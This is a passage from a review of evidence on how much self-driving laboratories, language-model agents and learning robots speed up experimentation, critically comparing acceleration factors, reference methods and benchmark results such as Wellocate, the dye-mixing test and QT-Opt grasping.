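The 33 acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The highest comes from a simulation of palladium films, in which 100 adaptive experiments matched 10,000 random ones. The reviewers conclude that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, but their median also includes comparisons with other reference methods. Sorting the factors by reference method gives a different result.

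| Reference method | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| Human choice | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Well-planned schedules are unlikely to be seven times worse than random search, so the large factors in the second row probably result mostly from how researchers counted the experiments in a grid.

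Adesiji and colleagues also report that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of adjustable variables. They attribute this to the number of possible combinations, which multiplies with each added variable. Random search has to cover these combinations blindly, while an adaptive method can use its results to ignore most of them. The data only partly support the reported trend. The median factor is 2.5 for problems with up to three variables, 10 for those with four, and 7.4 for those with five to ten. Adaptive methods thus seem to gain less on very simple problems, but the factor does not clearly rise beyond four variables.

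The enhancement factor typically grows at first, peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then falls. For a reaction with three variables, the peak would come after 30 to 60 experiments. Early on, the adaptive method finds good settings quickly. Later it has little left to improve, while random search continues to make progress. The order of experiments hardly matters if a laboratory is going to test most of the possible settings.

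The reviewers tested these explanations by simulating searches for a single peak in a space with two variables. Making the peak higher relative to the median raised the enhancement factor but hardly changed the point in the search at which that factor was greatest. Making the peak steeper increased the number of experiments the adaptive method needed, roughly in proportion to the steepness. It also increased the method's advantage over random search, because narrow peaks slowed random search even more. Noise slowed the search most when the peak was steep. Real problems may have several peaks, or respond sharply to one variable and weakly to another, and the reviewers describe these simulations as only a rough guide.

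### Different goals for the same catalysts

Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, found that the gain from sequential learning depends more on the goal than on the choice of algorithm. They simulated searches using stored measurements of catalysts for producing oxygen from water. Each of the four datasets covers 2,121 mixtures of up to four metals from a set of six. They defined a good catalyst as one in the top 1 per cent, or 21 mixtures per dataset.

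Each adaptive search began with two random mixtures, and a program then repeatedly chose the untested mixture with the highest score:

score = λ × predicted activity + (1 − λ) × uncertainty

With λ at 1, the program always tests the mixture with the best predicted performance. With λ at 0, it tests the mixture whose predicted performance is most uncertain, purely to gain information. The team ran each version 50 times from different random starts.

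Adaptive choice helped only modestly in finding any one good catalyst. In the dataset the team used to compare three kinds of model, the typical acceleration factor ranged from just under 2 to 5. Random search has an even chance of finding a good catalyst by about the 69th test. The models needed 10 to 100 results before they made reliable predictions, so adaptive choice could save little time.

The gain was much larger when the goal was to find all the good catalysts. To find 80 per cent of them, a random search has to test about 80 per cent of the collection, or 1,700 mixtures, while the two better models needed around 100. The paper's headline figure of up to 20-fold acceleration comes from this kind of task, so a company that needs only one good catalyst should expect a smaller gain.

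Adaptive choice generally did not help with a third goal, predicting the activity of every mixture. Programs that gave half or more of the weight to predicted activity did worse than random search at every budget, because they learned little about poor catalysts. Choosing purely by uncertainty did better than random search only after 300 to more than 1,000 tests, depending on the dataset, and it slowed the search for good catalysts. In the worst cases, a method poorly suited to the goal needed more than 20 times as many experiments as random choice. Rohr and colleagues could not say whether adaptive methods speed up the discovery of underlying mechanisms, because they had no objective way to measure it.

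The savings also apply only to measurement. The laboratory printed, baked and aged the mixtures in large batches before measuring them one at a time, so adaptive choice does not shorten the ten hours of baking.

### Solar cells and gold particles

In *Machine Learning with Knowledge Constraints for Process Optimization* (2021), Liu, Rolston and colleagues ran both an adaptive search and a fixed design as physical experiments. They made solar cells from perovskite, a crystalline material that can be sprayed onto heated glass and hardened with a jet of plasma. They adjusted six variables, including temperature, spraying speed and gas flow, which gave 41,580 possible combinations.

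The adaptive search tested 100 combinations in five rounds of 20. The first round was a Latin hypercube, the next three used Bayesian optimisation, and the last explored a small region around the predicted best settings. Researchers inspected each film by eye, discarded 15 poor ones and made the rest into cells. The fixed design was a separate Latin hypercube of 50 combinations. The table also includes 45 combinations that researchers had chosen themselves in earlier work.

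| Search | Combinations made into cells | Above 15% efficiency | Above 17% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 85 | 45 | 10 |
| Latin hypercube | 50 | 6 | 1 |
| Earlier choices by researchers | 45 | 6 | 1 |

The paper reports a 47 per cent success rate for the adaptive search at the 15 per cent mark, which would mean 40 combinations, not 45. With either count, the rate was about four times that of the Latin hypercube. At the 17 per cent mark it was about six times as high, but the Latin hypercube produced only one cell at that mark, and a second would have reduced the ratio to about three.

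Counting good cells also favours the adaptive method, because it is meant to concentrate on promising settings while a Latin hypercube is meant to spread out. The two methods differed much less in their best cells. The adaptive search reached 18.5 per cent efficiency, and the Latin hypercube, which tested half as many combinations, did not reach 18 per cent. A manufacturer who needs a process that tolerates small variations might care about the number of good settings, but one who needs a single recipe would benefit less from the adaptive search. The comparison with the researchers' own choices is less informative because the researchers used different spray and plasma nozzles, and the adaptive search drew on their results.

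Liu and colleagues then fitted a model to all their results and used it to simulate longer searches. This time they included the one-variable-at-a-time method, near the trial-and-error end of the scale. To reach 80 per cent of the best simulated efficiency, Bayesian optimisation needed about 10 combinations and the one-at-a-time method about 55. Reaching 90 per cent took about 50 and 95 combinations respectively, so the acceleration factor fell from 5.5 to 1.9. After about 120 combinations, the one-at-a-time method was ahead. Bayesian optimisation had found the right region quickly, but its statistical model smoothed over the fine detail needed to find the exact peak.

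The review reports an acceleration factor of 61 for this study, relative to a Latin hypercube. The same adaptive method can therefore look 61 times faster, twice as fast or slower, depending on the reference and the target. The review also describes a tenfold gain in efficiency, but in Liu and colleagues' paper the tenfold gain is in the number of good settings found, not the efficiency of the cells.

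According to the review, Wu and colleagues compared an adaptive method with random search in physical experiments on gold nanoparticles. They wanted to make four-armed particles that interact with light in a particular way, and their robot could adjust seven variables. Each method had 30 experiments to meet four objectives, ranked by importance. Random search sometimes met three of the objectives but never the fourth.

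This is good evidence that the adaptive method did not succeed just by chance. The review lists an acceleration factor of 10. Random search never met the full goal, so nobody knows how many experiments it would have needed, and any factor for that goal can only be a minimum. Thirty experiments is also only about four per variable, well short of the 10 to 20 per variable at which the adaptive method's advantage usually peaks.

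### Better schedules and human experts

Few researchers would choose experiments at random if they had an alternative. Rohr and colleagues acknowledge this about random selection, their own reference method, and call for better reference methods. Comparing an adaptive method with a competent scientist following a well-planned schedule would be more useful, but there is little evidence from such comparisons.

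Rohr and colleagues warn that an unnecessarily fine grid makes an adaptive method look more effective than it is. In a problem with four variables, each halving of the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by about 16, usually without improving the best result much. Gongora and colleagues' factor of 18 comes from comparing 100 adaptive tests with all 1,800 tests in the grid, including repeats.

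More importantly, the scheduled searches in the review are all grids or Latin hypercubes, and the reference score is the best point tested. With a classical design, the experimenter would also fit a formula to the results to predict better settings. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes this step as a separate stage. For Liu and colleagues' six variables, a formula like the one for the pyrrolidine reaction would have 28 coefficients, which a schedule of about 50 runs could estimate. Liu and colleagues ruled out classical designs because they considered only versions that cut the full grid by a half or two-thirds, which they said would need more than 10,000 runs.

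The two approaches also have different aims. According to *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for planning experiments, classical designs try to describe how the result varies across the whole range of conditions, while Bayesian optimisation looks for the best point and should find it with far fewer experiments. Comparing them only by the best point found therefore ignores much of what a classical design provides. Rohr and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking could reverse if the goal were to predict results across the whole range.

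Classical designs also make drift easier to detect, an advantage that doesn't show up when methods are compared only by the number of experiments they need. *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media* found that adaptive methods did best at improving the nutrient mixtures in which cells grow, but that they rarely include the repeated runs and standard reference mixtures that would reveal drift. The paper recommends adding such controls to the adaptive search, which would use up some of the experiments it saves.

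There is even less evidence on human experts. The review has only two acceleration factors involving people, both 1.3, and one of them compares people with random search, not with an adaptive method. The other comes from a test in which people and an algorithm looked for the best temperature on a simulated curve. The people needed 13 or 14 trials, and the algorithm needed ten once it had suitable settings.

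Shields and colleagues ran a more substantial test, for which the review gives no acceleration factor. They asked 50 expert chemists to optimise a reaction by choosing experiments whose results were already recorded, and ran Bayesian optimisation 50 times on the same task. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they already knew what tends to work. By the 15th experiment, the algorithm was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. But because the chemists were working with stored data, they could not examine a failed reaction or change the list of ingredients.

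Engineers did better than Bayesian optimisation in a comparison on an industrial material. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a team that gave the method the same budget experienced engineers had used, 25 experiments in batches of ten, seven and eight. The team expected it to match or beat the engineers' designs, but versions that included expert knowledge as additional features failed, and the team had to simplify them. One likely reason is that each feature adds a dimension to the model, and 25 experiments are few even for two or three dimensions.

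### What people had already decided

In all these comparisons, people had chosen the variables and their ranges before the counted experiments began. Liu and colleagues set their six ranges using results from more than 300 earlier process conditions, three times as many as the adaptive search tested. Rohr and colleagues knew that steps of 10 per cent were fine enough because their laboratory had run millions of experiments over seven years. Adesiji and colleagues note that published comparisons often leave out this preparatory work. The reference methods also benefit from it, so the acceleration factor may still be a fair comparison, but it does not measure how many experiments an AI would need if it had to work out for itself which variables matter.

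The physical evidence is also thinner than seven factors suggest:

- A factor of 37.5 comes from light-emitting nanocrystals. A Latin hypercube used 150 experiments, and Bayesian optimisation then beat its best result in four. But the algorithm had learned from those 150 results, so it had really used 154.
- The review's table classes a factor of 20 for catalysts as physical, although its text says that the study used Rohr and colleagues' stored data.
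- Gongora and colleagues' factors of 18 and 56 come from the same comparison, and a third factor from the same group compares two versions of Bayesian optimisation.

That leaves three separate physical comparisons with a random or scheduled search. Their factors are 2.5, 10 and Gongora and colleagues' pair. Chance can also affect any single search, and the reviewers point out that the same laboratory could get a different factor if it repeated the comparison.

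Researchers who have built a self-driving laboratory have a reason to publish comparisons that justify it. About 60 per cent of the 111 studies reported no comparison, and nobody knows how comparisons in those studies would have turned out. None of the 33 factors in the review is below 1, yet Rohr and colleagues, who supplied two of them, also found methods that were far slower than random search. The median of 6 therefore describes typical published successes better than it predicts results on a new problem.

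### Newer comparisons

Some later work addresses these weaknesses. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026) judged each method on two goals at once, high activity and low loss of material, instead of a single number. But it compared the methods by replaying them on stored data. The paper acknowledges that replaying makes the methods look better than they would in a new search, because the stored data already include the good catalysts that the original campaign found.

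*Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes* provides a more complete basis for comparison because the chemists measured the yield of all 376 combinations on their list. They gave the Bayesian optimisation algorithm only the results for the 53 combinations it selected, in batches of 5, 24 and 24. The best of these gave a 65 per cent yield. A random selection of 53 would include any particular combination 14 per cent of the time, so the algorithm is unlikely to have succeeded by luck if only one or two combinations were that good. Researchers can check how many were in the full table, but few laboratories have the resources to measure every combination.

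Standard Bayesian optimisation can fail to beat random search. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared the two on four design problems. The standard method beat random search on three, but not on a catalyst problem that mixed numerical settings with choices between categories. A more advanced version beat random search on all four. This supports Rohr and colleagues' finding that an adaptive method has to suit the problem.

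Physical tests like the dye-mixing comparison by Qin and colleagues are still rare. A large test comparing an adaptive method with both a well-planned classical design and experienced scientists, with repeated runs of each, would answer most of the objections to the existing evidence.

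## Tests of language models as designers of experiments

In most of the laboratory comparisons, people chose the variables and their ranges, and a statistical program then chose the experiments. A large language model could do either job. Its prior knowledge may help it find a promising region in fewer experiments. But a good experimenter also revises the plan as results come in, and a model trained mainly on text may not do this well.

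### Whether the results make a difference

Early evidence was encouraging. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that looks for genes whose activity biologists can alter to change a chosen trait, such as how fast cells grow. Using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent was on average 21 per cent better than Bayesian optimisation at picking relevant genes across six datasets, and 46 per cent better on the harder task of picking among genes that cells can live without.

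The agent could have achieved this by learning from each round of results or by remembering what biologists have written about those genes. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested which it was by shuffling the results, so that a gene with a strong effect might appear to have none. An agent that learns from results should then do much worse. Their agents did as well as before, and classical statistical methods consistently beat them on both gene and molecule tasks.

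Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, describe this finding as showing that the agents' choices did not change. But the reported result is about performance, and an agent could choose different genes and still score the same. Either way, the agents looked adaptive but gained nothing from their experiments, performing no better than a fixed design written from memory would have.

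Newer models do learn something from results. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Wainrib and colleagues that used a real CRISPR screen, in which biologists disable many genes to see what each one does. In that study, shuffling the results removed the agent's gain. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) compared language models with and without the results of earlier rounds, and the results helped every model family, though the gain was limited. AssayFormer, a program trained specifically to adapt to results, did poorly without them but gained much more from them, and it beat all the language models that worked alone.

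### Splitting a budget of noisy measurements

An experimenter also has to decide which results to trust. Karim and Keon built a simulated laboratory campaign, Wellocate, to test how language models divide a budget between trying new candidates and re-testing old ones. Each candidate is a string of four letters from a 20-letter alphabet, like a protein that a biologist varies at four positions. Of the 160,000 candidates, only the top 7 per cent work, and the simulator rejects orders for the others.

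The model orders four measurements in each of 15 rounds, or 60 in total. About 15 per cent of valid orders fail and return nothing. The rest return the candidate's true value plus a random error, typically 7.3 per cent of that value. At the end the model names one candidate and receives its true value as a score. For a candidate worth 8, a single reading has a typical error of 0.58. Averaging four readings halves that error, but it uses three measurements that could have gone to new candidates.

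Karim and Keon tested Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, two Gemini models from Google and DeepSeek V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used one computer-generated set of values and real measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the amino-acid names scrambled so that the models could not answer from memory. They also ran three scripted rules:

- The guessing rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries candidates one letter away from it. This is close to trial and error.
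- The informed rule does the same but knows in advance which candidates work.
- The model-guided rule, a simple adaptive design, estimates what each letter adds at each position and tries the combinations with the highest predicted values. It re-tests one leading candidate each round and its top four in the last three rounds.

| Model or rule | Share of re-tests, generated values | Final pick, generated values | Final pick, GB1 | Final pick, PhoQ |
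|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 | 2.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 | 1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 | 2.05 |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | 6.02 | 2.63 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 5.61 | 1.89 |

On the generated values, all five models finished not far below the guessing rule. Every campaign started from a candidate with a value of 6.87. The guessing rule improved on that by about 1.0, and the models improved on it by 0.75 to 0.89. The guessing rule had an advantage, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which setting worked best.

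The three models that re-tested most were good at picking the best candidate they had measured, but they measured too few. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign, and DeepSeek V3.1 tried 2.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, re-tested too little. In 78 per cent of its campaigns on the generated values, it had measured its final pick only once, so it often chose a candidate with a lucky reading.

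Re-testing helps little on the real proteins, where the best scripted rule used at most 1 per cent of its measurements for it. The top candidates differ by much more than the noise, so a single reading rarely puts them in the wrong order. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the guessing rule on both proteins, but it named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 GB1 campaigns and, for PhoQ, the same candidate in 14 of 30. Once Karim and Keon allowed for these repeats, neither lead was clear. On PhoQ, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as the guessing rule under the same random conditions.

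Karim and Keon then tried to help the three models that re-tested heavily. A running summary of all readings and a note explaining how the letters determine a candidate's value each changed the share of re-tests by less than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple statistical model, cut the share by 18 to 31 points. On GB1, the same list raised the value of the final picks by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. These models seem to have re-tested mainly because they had run out of new candidates to suggest.

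The list made no detectable difference to the final picks of GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karim and Keon replayed Gemini 3.1 Pro's campaigns, using the last round to re-test its three leading candidates. This recovered only about 23 per cent of the loss from picking the wrong candidate, because the model had measured dozens of candidates only once and had just four measurements to check them.

These agents were deliberately simple. They had no tools, ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and received a prompt that did not mention measurement error. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.7 still spent 69 per cent of its measurements on re-tests and Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 82 per cent, so more reasoning alone did not solve the problem. Practice may help more. Karim and Keon trained a small program by reinforcement learning on other generated values, and it made better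 final picks than all five language models under the same conditions.

### Mixing dyes with a real robot

A language model that could write and run code did much better in the physical dye-mixing test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and a Bayesian optimiser choose amounts of red, yellow and blue dye and water, totalling 250 microlitres. The goal was to match a target mixture's absorption of light at three wavelengths, to within the instrument's stated error. The prompt called the quantities *x* and *y*, so the model could not use its knowledge of colour. Each campaign consisted of 48 mixtures, made one after another.

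| Target | Mixtures needed by Claude Opus 5 | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 |

Claude Opus 5 began every campaign with the same five mixtures: equal parts of all four liquids, then each liquid by itself. This small fixed design suits the problem, because if absorbance were exactly proportional to the amount of each dye, the four pure liquids would be enough to predict any mixture. On the third target, one reading levelled off at high concentrations, so a straight-line formula failed. The model then wrote code to fit curves that level off and used them to search for a better mixture.

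The optimiser had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the language model had no such requirement. After the opening mixtures, Claude Opus 5 needed another 5 to reach the first target and 18 to reach the second, while the optimiser needed 9 and 22. The optimiser's longer opening therefore accounts for 7 of the 11 extra mixtures it used on each target. This subtraction is rough, since both methods learned from their openings, but it suggests that an optimiser with a shorter, planned start would have come closer to the language model's results. The longer opening doesn't explain why the optimiser missed the third target, even after it had selected 36 mixtures itself.

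Qin and colleagues ran only one campaign per target and method, so chance could explain some of the difference. The acceleration factors on the first two targets are 2.1 and 1.5, well below the median of 6 in published comparisons, but the reference method here was itself adaptive. The test is good evidence that a language model with code can run a simple physical search efficiently, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-configured optimiser.

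### Letting the language model propose the laws

Other researchers use language models to find the law behind the results, not just a good recipe. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) simulated 57 enzyme reactions, each with a hidden formula for its speed. The formula could involve up to seven inputs: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. Language models propose several formulas, and a program picks an experiment for which the formulas predict different results. Once one formula looks stable, the program chooses experiments to determine its constants.

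With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model, LLM-AutoSciLab found the correct form of the law in 35 per cent of the tasks. When GPT-4o-mini chose the experiments by itself, with or without code, it never found the correct form. It tended to write down a textbook formula without testing which inputs mattered. LLM-AutoSciLab did substantially worse when Kabra and colleagues removed the step that picks experiments by disagreement.

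A Bayesian design method without a language model found 32 per cent of the laws. Kabra and colleagues stress the hardest tasks, where their system, LLM-AutoSciLab, found 43 per cent and the Bayesian method found none. But the published percentages are consistent with 12 successes in 38 tasks for the Bayesian method and 20 in 57 for LLM-AutoSciLab. If so, the Bayesian method attempted only three hard tasks, while LLM-AutoSciLab attempted 21. On the easy and medium tasks together, the Bayesian method would have succeeded in 12 of 35 and LLM-AutoSciLab in 11 of 36.

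Murphy used the same family of simulated reactions, with 1 per cent noise, to test his Model Discovery Agent. It limits the language model to proposing laws and leaves the rest to statistics:

1. The program starts with three measurements, at a low, medium and high concentration of the starting substance. It also has up to 21 candidate laws, nine from textbooks and the rest from the language model.
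2. It fits the constants in each law to the data and gives each law a weight.
3. It looks for the experiment on which the weighted laws disagree most, and runs it.
4. It refits and reweights the laws. If the best one still fits badly, the language model sees the errors and proposes six more.

The weights reward a close fit and penalise complexity. In the main version, the weight of a law is proportional to e^(−BIC/2), where

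BIC = *N* log(*RSS*/*N*) + *C* log *N*

Here *N* is the number of measurements, *RSS* is the sum of squared errors scaled by the expected noise, and *C* is the number of constants in the law. With 15 measurements, an extra constant divides a law's weight by √15, or about 3.9, unless a better fit offsets this.

To choose an experiment *a*, the program maximises the disagreement

*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ₘ(*μ*ₘ(*a*) − *μ̄*(*a*))²

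where *w*ₘ is the weight of law *m*, *μ*ₘ(*a*) is its prediction and *μ̄*(*a*) is the weighted average prediction. If two equally weighted laws predict rates of 4 and 6, *V* is 1. If they predict 2 and 8 under other conditions, *V* is 9, and the program runs the experiment under those conditions. This is a quick substitute for expected information gain. It ignores the fact that the noise in these simulations grows with the reaction rate, so it does not always find the most informative experiment.

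Murphy compared this rule with random experiments on 12 of the reactions, with three runs each. Both versions began with the same three measurements and then collected 12 more. After all 15, the squared prediction error with designed experiments was 0.314 times the error with random ones, which corresponds to a cut of about 44 per cent in the typical error (the square root). With a slower method that tracks many possible values of the constants, the ratio was 0.132, a cut of about 64 per cent. Although design helped the slower method more, the faster method made better predictions overall. These ratios compare errors after a fixed number of experiments, so they do not measure how many experiments design saved.

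Murphy also compared the whole system with LLM-AutoSciLab, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model in both. A run passes if its final law predicts reaction rates under new conditions accurately enough.

| System | Pass rate after 20 experiments | Pass rate after 25 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model Discovery Agent | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 15.8% | 15.8% |

Both systems choose experiments on which the candidate laws disagree, so this gap does not measure how much choosing experiments that way helps. Murphy's program also starts with nine textbook laws, which are the correct answers to nine of the 57 tasks. Even if it passed every run on those nine, it must have passed about 74 per cent of the runs on the other 48 after 25 experiments. Murphy corrected a flaw in how LLM-AutoSciLab selected its final law, which made the comparison fairer, but Kabra and colleagues had developed that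 system on noise-free data.

The language model's proposals also mattered. When Murphy restricted the program to the nine textbook laws, its pass rate after 15 experiments was 33 percentage points lower. When he had the language model predict reaction rates directly from the data, without writing down a law, it did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those his program chose. Murphy explains that experiments that distinguish between formulas are not necessarily the most useful examples for a language model. The best experiment therefore depends partly on how the learner will use the result.

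### Dividing the work with a statistical optimiser

Language models and optimisers can also share a search for a good recipe. Gupta and colleagues proposed a simple version in which the language model's knowledge guides the search and a nearest-neighbour method picks the experiments. It matched or beat the other methods they tested. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026) examined a version in which a language model chooses the ingredients and Bayesian optimisation sets the amounts.

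In 24 simulated tasks, each method tried to match the nutrients in a meat or dairy product using plant ingredients, and could test ten batches of three recipes. When the scores had no noise, the hybrid with Claude Opus 4.7 finished at a distance of 0.34 from the target, compared with 0.44 for the model alone and about 0.5 for standard Bayesian optimisation. When the scores were noisy, the hybrid finished at 0.48 and the model alone at 0.68. The model alone stopped improving after its first noisy batch, and telling it how noisy the scores were did not help.

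The language models were better at choosing ingredients than amounts, and wrong amounts accounted for most of the error in their first recipes. When Thomas and colleagues tested recipes one at a time without noise, Claude Opus 4.7 alone was the best method on 14 of the 24 tasks after five recipes, but the hybrid was best on 18 after 20 recipes. A language model can therefore start a search well, while an optimiser makes better use of a larger number of experiments.

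A hybrid can also fail badly if the language model leaves out something important. Suppose that six of 200 variables matter and that an expert includes each of them with probability *p*. The expert lists all six with probability *p*⁶, which is 53 per cent when *p* is 0.9 but less than one in 10,000 when *p* is 0.2. When Thomas and colleagues simulated this case, a hybrid with the weaker expert did worse than random search because it used its whole budget on the wrong variables.

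They also tried the hybrid method on real food, using a company's language-model agent to pick seven ingredients for a plant-based yogurt from a database of about 88,000. Over 30 recipes, the best score from a tasting panel rose from 0.767 to 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. A professional food scientist who started from the same recipe reached 0.867 in about the same 40 hours. But the scientist was new to plant-based dairy and made one recipe at a time, while the hybrid method made three at a time. Each approach was also tried only once. About two-thirds of the hybrid method's improvement came from its first batch, which spread recipes across the range before Bayesian optimisation began.

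In *La Agente Óptima*, the agent writes a program to run Bayesian optimisation, then supervises it and steps in when something needs interpretation. In its chemistry campaign of 23 experiments, the yield rose from 30 to 59 per cent. In another campaign, which adjusted how a liquid spreads on a surface, the agent noticed and corrected a faulty measurement. It also concluded that the available ingredients probably could not reach the target and recommended changing them, whereas an optimiser alone would have kept searching among the same ingredients.

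The paper also describes a catalyst search with 25 variables in which a language model chose the experiments directly. The model concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection revealed. With the same limit of 160 experiments, a team of experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. The experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, while the model spent about one hour.

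### Why the studies disagree

Tools explain part of the difference between the dye test and Wellocate. Claude Opus 5 could fit curves to its data, while the models in Wellocate had to judge dozens of noisy readings without using code for calculations. But models with access to code do not always use it well. Thomas and colleagues gave three agents a programming tool, and in 100 of 168 runs the agents fitted no model to their data. No agent ran Bayesian optimisation, even when told that the software was installed.

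The agents also differed in what they could remember. Claude Opus 5 worked in one continuous conversation, so its earlier reasoning and plans stayed available. In Wellocate, each round started with only a list of past orders and readings. Losing a plan after every round may have been the main problem. Poor record-keeping probably was not, since a tidier list hardly changed the amount of re-testing.

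Language models are less reliable at choosing experiments directly when measurements are noisy. The dye-reading instrument was accurate to within about 1 to 3 per cent plus a small constant, compared with a typical error of 7.3 per cent in Wellocate. In the food simulations without noise, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each did about as well as the hybrid. When noise was added, GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse than the hybrid, while the gap for Gemini 4 Argon could have been due to chance. The three heavy re-testers in Wellocate still used half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests when every reading was exact, so noise does not explain all of their re-testing.

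Prior knowledge can make an agent look like a better experimenter than it is. Real gene names let a language model make good choices before the first result, so a high score on a gene task may be weak evidence of its ability to adapt. The dye test and Wellocate hid the names, which isolates that ability but removes an advantage the model would have in a real laboratory. *Biology-in-the-loop* separates prior knowledge from adaptation by running each model with and without results.

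The models also come from different generations. Gupta and colleagues' negative result dates from 2025, and later models have gained from real feedback. But the studies also used different tasks and tools, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to better models. Even among recent models, more statistical analysis did not always lead to better experiments. Of the three agents that Thomas and colleagues gave a programming tool, Gemini 4 Argon fitted Gaussian processes most often and had the worst final score.

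## Robots that learn by practice

Trial and error makes most sense when nobody can predict exactly what an action will do but anyone can see whether it worked. Many physical skills are like this. Suppose a robot lifts an object of mass *m* between two fingers, each pressing with force *F*. The object stays in place if

2*μF* ≥ *mg*

Here *g* is the strength of gravity and *μ* measures the friction between the fingers and the object. For a half-kilogram object, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons if *μ* is 0.5, and 8.2 newtons if it is 0.3. Engineers rarely know *μ* for an unfamiliar object, or exactly where the fingers will touch it, and cloth and cardboard bend. But a robot can squeeze, lift and check whether the object came up. It needs only a good policy, a rule for turning what it senses into movements. The policy can work without anyone knowing *μ*.

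Learning has replaced much of the calculation in robotics. Platt (2022) explains in *Grasp Learning* that engineers traditionally treated grasping as a planning problem, calculating contact positions and forces that would hold an object. Neural networks that choose a grasp directly from a camera image are now much more common. They work well for cluttered piles and objects of unknown shape, where the information required for the older calculations is missing.

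### Hundreds of thousands of grasps

The first systems needed a lot of practice. Platt describes one from 2016, by Pinto and Gupta, that made 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 hours of robot time and could then pick up 66 per cent of new objects lying by themselves. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used seven robot arms at Google to collect more than 580,000 grasp attempts on about 1,000 objects over four months. They put the total at about 800 robot-hours, but the true figure may be higher, because that allows only about five seconds per attempt and an attempt could involve up to 20 movements.

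Before each movement, the program sampled 64 possible movements, and a neural network predicted from the camera image how likely each was to end in a successful grasp. The program then sampled 64 more that resembled the best six, and the robot carried out the one rated most likely to succeed. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the robot ended up holding something, minus 0.05 for each step it took. The robot checked each grasp itself by dropping the object and comparing camera images, so it could practise unattended at night and at weekends.

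This is on the trial-and-error half of the scale, because the program chose movements for their predicted success rather than for what they would reveal. The team began with a simple script that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time, since completely random movements would almost never have lifted anything. The learned policy took over once it succeeded 50 per cent of the time.

The final policy succeeded in 96 per cent of 714 attempts on objects it had not practised with. It had also learned techniques that nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip and following a ball that rolled away. Through trial and error, it had learned to run small experiments, probing objects to find a good grip.

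Success depended on more than the number of attempts. An earlier system by Levine and colleagues, trained on 900,000 grasps, succeeded 78 per cent of the time in the same test. QT-Opt reached 87 per cent with its original 580,000 attempts. Another 28,000, made using the policy while it was still learning, raised this to 96 per cent. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that these later attempts helped because they exposed grasps that the policy wrongly expected to succeed.

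Better measurements also improved performance without more practice. In a separate test on the same stored attempts, a policy that used only the camera image succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Adding the gripper's height and whether it was open increased this to 70 per cent.

Built-in knowledge can reduce the practice a robot needs even further. Platt describes a 2022 network by Zhu and colleagues designed so that when an object is rotated, the predicted grasp rotates with it. It needed only about 500 example grasps to reach a 95 per cent success rate on easy objects in clutter and 87 per cent on hard ones. But it was limited to grasps from directly above, which is a simpler problem than controlling the whole movement.

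### Nineteen minutes of practice

By 2026, robots could learn some tasks in less than half an hour. In EXPO-FT, by Dong and colleagues, a robot practised eight tasks, including flipping a plastic egg in a pan, potting a pool ball and threading a flower into a wine bottle. After 14 to 35 minutes of practice per task (19.1 on average), it succeeded in all 30 trials of each task. A robot with a true success rate of 90 per cent would have about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding 30 times out of 30 on any one task, so a perfect score on all eight is strong evidence of reliability.

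The system starts with π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Such models take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Practice then works as follows:

1. The pretrained model proposes eight short sequences of movements.
2. A small second policy makes a slightly edited version of each, which gives 16 candidates.
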